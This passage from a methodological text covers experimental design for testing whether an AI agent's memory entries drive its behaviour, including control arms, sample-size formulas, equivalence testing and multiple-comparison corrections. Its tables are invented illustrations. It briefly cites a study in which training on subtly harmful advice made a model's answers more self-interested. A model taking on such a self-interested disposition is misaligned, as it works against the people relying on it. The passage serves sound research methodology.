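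Sampling works for larger groups. To estimate Shapley values, researchers choose a random order, add the entries one by one, record how much each changes the score, and repeat with new orders. *MeClear* uses 16 orders. According to Yang and colleagues, the chance that at least one of K estimates is off by ε or more after L orders is at most

2K exp(−Lε²/2).

For five entries, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 4,200 orders. The formula assumes the worst case, so real errors are usually smaller, but it gives no useful guarantee at this precision for 16 orders. The bound also excludes errors in the scores themselves, which are estimated from a limited number of runs.

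For stores with hundreds of entries, researchers can first narrow the candidates. In *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues look for the K most influential texts by dividing the texts into 2K groups and scoring each group as a unit. They keep the K groups with the highest scores, split each in half, and repeat until every group contains one text. With 200 texts and K = 5, the search starts with ten groups of 20 and needs about six rounds. The search can lose an entry if it has already discarded the group containing that entry's partner.

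In *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues also depart from the usual Shapley calculation by averaging only a text's largest contributions, for example the top 20%. They do this because a text that needs another text to have an effect adds little in most of the sampled combinations. This makes important texts easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Researchers can use such scores to choose a few entries to test, then measure their effects with a factorial design.

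All these designs require the other retrieved entries to stay fixed. If the system replaces each removed entry with another, a combination meant to contain only two entries will also contain several replacements. Reusing a recorded context solves this when retrieval happens once, at the start. An agent that opens files during the task may search differently after the first change, so no single recording covers what it would read. In that case, researchers can limit the store in every arm to the entries under test and a fixed set of others that always reach the context, which leaves the system no replacements to retrieve.

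## One design that combines the controls

The original Friday experiment had two arms, and many explanations fit its five-point difference. Most of these explanations predict different results once researchers add six more arms. The full design varies only the memory store. It keeps the same agent and the same outcome, which is the share of Friday deployments the agent postpones.

### Eight versions of the memory store

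| Arm | What the memory store contains |
|---|---|
| Intact | The original entries |
| Sham edit | The original entries minus an unrelated one of the same length, with the same kind of gap |
| Target removed | The original entries minus the Friday note |
| Wide deletion | The original entries minus the note, its copies, everything derived from it, and enough clues to break every sufficient set |
| Rebuilt | The notes that the agent wrote in a replay of its history without the failed Friday deployment |
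| Swapped | The original entries, with the backup and the failure moved to Tuesday wherever an entry mentions or implies the day |
| Target alone | The Friday note and nothing else |
| No memory | Nothing |

Researchers send every arm the same set of requests, some for a Friday and some for a Tuesday. The agent works in a copy of the company's systems where it can't open the backup scheduler, so it can't rediscover the deleted information.

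The sham arm is the baseline for the target-removed arm. The wide deletion removes more entries, so it needs its own sham that removes the same number of unrelated entries. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a matched sham. An image editor removed an object from each of 500 pictures, and the same editor then processed the same pictures with instructions to change nothing. Removing the object shifted the model's answers by about 0.06 more than the sham did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because both edits used the same pictures, the researchers could compute the difference for each picture. The Friday experiment can likewise compute the difference for each request.

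### What to settle before the first run

Researchers who make their choices after seeing the results can unknowingly favour the answer they expect. They should write down at least the following beforehand.

The definition of the outcome needs to cover awkward cases, since an agent might postpone the release, start it, ask for confirmation, or start it and then roll it back. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises choosing one primary measure and keeping it, whatever the results. Here the primary measure could be the share of runs in which the agent ends the session without starting the deployment and proposes a later time. The number of steps before the decision can be a secondary measure.

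A program can do the scoring by checking the deployment log instead of interpreting the agent's message. Anyone who scores replies by hand shouldn't know which arm each reply came from. The researchers should keep every reply in case the scoring program has a fault.

The deletion list names each entry that the wide deletion removes and explains why. Whoever writes the list should finish it before anyone runs the deletion arms. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding entries until the behaviour changes.

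Researchers can rerun retrieval after each edit, or they can reuse the context from the intact arm and remove the target. They should choose one version as the main analysis. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, uses the second approach. It deletes one of ten retrieved documents, gives the agent the other nine, and replays the task from the same logged point, so everything before the deletion is identical in both arms.

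Write permissions should be the same in every arm. The simplest rule is to let the agent read its store but not change it, and to start each run from a fresh copy.

The model's settings also belong on the list, including whether it reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. The harmful advice made the model's answers 30 percentage points more self-interested with reasoning off, but only about one point more, which could be chance, with reasoning on. The effect of deleting a memory entry might also depend on this setting.

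Finally, researchers need a rule for failed runs. They can exclude a run because the model provider had an outage, but not because the agent behaved oddly. A run in which the agent reaches its step limit without deciding counts as a result, and such runs may be more common in one arm than in another. Krishnamachari recommends reporting how many runs were excluded and, if it matters, giving the results with and without them.

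### Reading the pattern across arms

The table gives invented postponement rates, in percent, for six patterns. The rates are for Friday requests unless the row is marked Tuesday. Each column heading is the conclusion that the pattern supports.

| Arm | Needs this note | Needs the fact, from any entry | Uses the note but would wait anyway | Waits after any warning | Reacts to the edit | Unclear |
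|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Intact, Tuesday | 15 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| Sham edit | 88 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 45 | 88 |
| Target removed | 25 | 86 | 85 | 40 | 42 | 85 |
| Wide deletion | 22 | 25 | 84 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Rebuilt | 20 | 22 | 84 | 35 | 86 | 75 |
| Swapped | 25 | 26 | 35 | 87 | 44 | 80 |
| Swapped, Tuesday | 84 | 85 | 80 | 86 | 17 | 20 |
| Target alone | 80 | 82 | 88 | 80 | 35 | 60 |
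| No memory | 20 | 20 | 83 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Someone who ran only the intact and target-removed arms would see a drop of four or five points in three of the columns and 48 to 65 points in the other three, and could not tell from either result which of the three columns applied.

If the agent needs this particular note, it stops postponing when the note is deleted, and with the swapped store it postpones on Tuesdays instead of Fridays. If it needs the fact but can get it from any entry that contains it, deleting the note alone changes little, and the agent postpones less often only after the wide deletion.

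An agent that would wait anyway postpones 83% of Friday deployments even with no memory, so deleting entries can't lower the rate much. With the swapped store, however, the agent releases on most Fridays and waits on Tuesdays, which shows that it still uses the note.

In the fourth pattern, the agent postpones Tuesday deployments too, although its note is about Fridays. The note makes the agent cautious regardless of the day. Researchers can't tell from these arms whether the agent needs a warning or would respond the same way to any text in that place. If this pattern appears, they should add an arm with a filler note.

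When the agent reacts to the edit itself, the sham lowers the postponement rate almost as much as the real deletion does. The agent may have stopped trusting its notes because they look damaged. With the rebuilt store, which has no visible damage and no record of the failure, it still postpones 86% of Friday deployments, so it evidently has other reasons to wait.

The last column remains ambiguous even with all eight arms. The wide deletion lowers the rate to 30%, which suggests that the agent needed the fact. But an agent whose history never included the failure still postpones 75% of the time, and moving the backup to Tuesday hardly changes the rate. Perhaps the agent never used the day, and the wide deletion lowered the rate by removing something else, such as a general warning about the database. Or perhaps the agent did rely on the fact but distrusted the swapped version, while the rebuilt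 agent happened to write a different note that also favours waiting. A second wide deletion, using a different minimal cut, would help test the first explanation, and reading the notes from several rebuilt histories would help test the second.

Real results will be less tidy than these columns, because several explanations can each account for part of an effect. An agent might have a surviving copy of the fact and also know the usual advice about Fridays. The sizes of the differences then matter more than which column fits best.

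### Which arms to run first

On a small budget, researchers should start with the intact and no-memory arms. If the two rates are close, as they would be for an agent that waits even without memory, deletions are unlikely to lower the rate much, and the swapped store is the best next step. If the no-memory rate is much lower, the wide deletion and its sham should come next. A clear difference between those two justifies running the target-removed arm, which shows whether the note was necessary, and the swapped store, which shows whether its content was. The rebuilt arm can come last because it requires replaying the agent's history several times. The target-alone arm is cheap but tests only whether the note is enough without other entries.

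Before trusting a null result from any of these arms, researchers should check that the experiment can detect an effect. Kaplan did this by creating changes of known strength. The equivalent in the Friday experiment is to plant an arbitrary note, such as a client's request for no releases on Wednesdays, and confirm that deleting it changes the postponement rate for Wednesdays.

Cloos and colleagues put the model fees for their whole study at about $8,000 and describe roughly 1,300 hours of agent time, or about six dollars an hour averaged over expensive and cheap models. At that price, eight arms of 97 one-hour runs would cost about $4,700, and eight arms of 430 would cost about $21,000. A single deployment request should take much less than an hour.

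### How many runs an effect requires

Making the model less random doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. This was also true at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely next word. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. These success rates are averages over 500 tasks, so the outcome of a single Friday request is far less predictable.

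Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the postponement rate from p₁ = 60% to p₂ = 40%. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is

n = [z₁₋α/₂ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, α is the accepted risk of a false positive, and β is the accepted risk of missing the effect. The z values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test with α = 5% and 80% power (β = 20%), they are 1.960 and 0.842, which gives

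n = (1.960 × 0.707 + 0.842 × 0.693)² / 0.04 ≈ 96.9,

or 97 runs per arm. This assumes independent runs, arms of equal size, and a single planned comparison. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 107. With only five runs per arm, that test would detect the fall about 5% of the time.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. A fall from 90% to 20% takes about ten runs per arm, but a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 690. Other work with agents has found similar requirements. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting the benefit of a model upgrade in its coding task would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart would take 39 to 113.

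Some requests are easier to postpone than others, so comparing the arms request by request can reduce noise. Researchers should also interleave runs from the different arms in random order. In Kaplan's study, the same unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances, so running one arm on Monday and the next on Thursday could create a difference of that size.

Splitting the intact arm into two random halves provides a check on this design, because the halves should differ only by chance. Kaplan made the same check by having each version of the models answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected when nothing has changed.

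### Showing that a deletion made no difference

A test that fails to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for showing that an effect is negligible. Researchers first choose a bound, the largest effect that they would consider too small to matter. They then run two tests, one for each direction, of whether the data rule out an effect larger than the bound. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the two arms are equivalent within that bound. Checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bound in both directions leads to the same decision.

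In the Friday example, with 200 runs in each arm, that interval runs from −0.4 to 10.4 points. It includes zero and extends beyond 10, so with a bound of 10 points the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Researchers should report the result as inconclusive and state that an effect of up to 10.4 points is not ruled out.

The number of runs per arm needed to show equivalence within a bound δ, when both arms have the same true rate p, is

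n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / δ².

For p = 50%, δ = 10 points, α = 5% for each of the two tests, and 80% power, this is

n = 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.01 ≈ 428,

so researchers should plan for about 430. That is more than four times as many runs as it takes to detect the fall from 60% to 40%, mainly because the bound is half as large as that fall.

The calculation assumes that the deletion has no effect. If the deletion lowers the rate by two points, the chance of showing equivalence with 430 runs drops from 80% to about 73%. If it lowers the rate by five points, the chance drops to about 43%. When the baseline rate is near 90%, about 155 runs per arm are enough for the same bound, because results vary less there. Halving the bound to five points quadruples the number of runs at any baseline rate.

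The choice of bound needs a reason. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. Acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to cause this, so showing that it changed by less than 0.1 is evidence against that explanation. In the Friday example, the intact agent might postpone 60 percentage points more often than an agent with no memory. If deleting the note changes the rate by less than 10 points, losing the note can't account for most of that gap.

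Choosing whatever bound the sample can support is less convincing. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a study of brain recordings, derived its bounds from the number of trials, using essentially the same formula in reverse. Bounds derived this way show how precise the experiment was, but not whether an effect inside them would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds beforehand, based on the smallest effect of interest.

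If the sham and target-removed arms give equivalent results, that shows only that removing the note made little difference. The agent that can get the fact from any entry and the one that would wait anyway could both produce this result.

### Twelve tests with five runs per arm

The Eko experiments compared five intact runs with five edited runs on four tasks for each of three agents, which makes twelve tests. Cloos and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the ten scores and asks whether one arm has unusually high ranks. If the deletion does nothing, each way of dividing ten ranks into two groups of five is equally likely. There are 252 ways. The most extreme result is that every score in one arm beats every score in the other, and this can happen in two ways, once in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided exact p-value is therefore

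2/252 ≈ 0.008.

The more tests researchers run, the more likely at least one p-value is to fall below 0.05 by chance. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, the probability is about 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. No result from five runs per arm can meet that threshold. Even if an agent built a thousand towers in every intact run and none in any edited run, the p-value would be 0.008.

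*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction as an option, which is usually more lenient. Holm's correction doesn't help here because it also compares the smallest p-value with 0.0042. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, rather than the chance of any false positive. Two p-values of 0.008 would both pass under this method, because its threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0083.

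Studies in other fields have the same limit. *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, a genetics study with nine paired samples and 24 tests, calculated that its smallest possible corrected p-value was 0.096, so it reported uncorrected values with a warning. *New Elastic Fiber Formation Can Be Induced by Intradermal Injection*, a study with five mice in each group, planned only four comparisons for each outcome. Its smallest possible p-value, 0.008, is 0.032 after multiplying by four, so a result could still fall below 0.05.

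Taken together, the Eko findings are still good evidence that some of the edits mattered. Cloos and colleagues describe four changes among the twelve comparisons. If the deletions had done nothing, four or more of twelve independent tests would give p-values below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. No single comparison could pass a Bonferroni correction, but one more run per arm would have made that possible, because six runs against six allow a p-value as low as 2/924, or about 0.002.

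The eight-arm design is exposed to the same problem, because eight arms can be compared in 28 pairs. Researchers can limit the main analysis to four comparisons:

- the sham with the target-removed arm, on Fridays
- the second sham with the wide deletion, on Fridays
- the intact store with the swapped store, on Tuesdays
- the target alone with no memory, on Fridays

The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0125, and detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 138 runs per arm instead of 97. Researchers can still use the remaining comparisons to interpret the pattern if they label them as exploratory.

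### Why runs of one agent are not separate agents

A hundred runs with the same memory store can precisely measure the effect of deleting a note from that store, but they show almost nothing about how other agents would respond, because the store's history occurred only once. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares this to one participant reading 40 sentences. Treating the 40 responses as if they came from 40 people is an error called pseudoreplication.

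*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows how much treating episodes from the same agent as independent can affect p-values. The researchers switched off an entry in a model's record of an agent's beliefs and measured how the model's prediction of the agent's goal changed. The 480 test episodes came from only 15 agents. Tests that treated the episodes as independent gave very small p-values on both test sets. When the researchers grouped the episodes by agent, the p-value rose to 0.052 on one set and was 0.0006 on the other.

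*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of variation separately. It studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, skills or memories, and repeated each method at least eight times. Scores from repeated tests of the same rewritten text had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The true quality of the texts from different repetitions had a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points. A claim about one fixed text has to account only for the variation between tests, but a claim about the method that produced it has to account for both kinds.

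The same distinction applies to deletions. Suppose researchers delete the same kind of note from A agents and test each agent r times in each arm. To detect an average effect Δ with 80% power, they need approximately

A = (2.80/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²/r),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between agents and σ²/r is the noise in one agent's measured effect. If the average effect is a fall from 60% to 40% and τ is 25 points, then 20 runs per arm require 17 agents, or 680 runs in total. Increasing this to 100 runs per arm still requires 14 agents and takes 2,800 runs. Beyond a certain point, more runs of the same agents are mostly wasted.

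The rebuilt arm has this problem even when the question concerns a single agent, since each replay of the history produces a different store. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that language models express, gives the standard correction. With m runs per store, and a share ρ of the variation coming from differences between stores, the number of runs shrinks by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

If runs on the same rebuilt store have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, a hundred runs spread over five stores give about as much information as 21 independent runs, while the same hundred spread over twenty stores give about as much as 56. *GYROval* also warns that with only 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate may actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

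How researchers choose agents affects what they can conclude. Cloos and colleagues chose three of 13 agents for the content of their notes, and Agent 7 also stood out as a weak builder. The measured effects are still fair estimates for those three because both arms used fresh runs. But an agent chosen for a striking note probably shows a larger effect than a typical agent with a similar note. Kaplan chose two traits because they had changed most clearly in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions to measure them. The change in self-interest was about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 with the new questions.

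Researchers can avoid this selection by setting a rule before they read the notes in detail, such as testing every agent whose store mentions the technique, or a random sample of them. Almost all of the 13 Eko agents had discovered rock-shattering, so the same deletion was possible in nearly every one. Even if every agent responds in the same direction, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three agents, but it can reach 0.03 with six.
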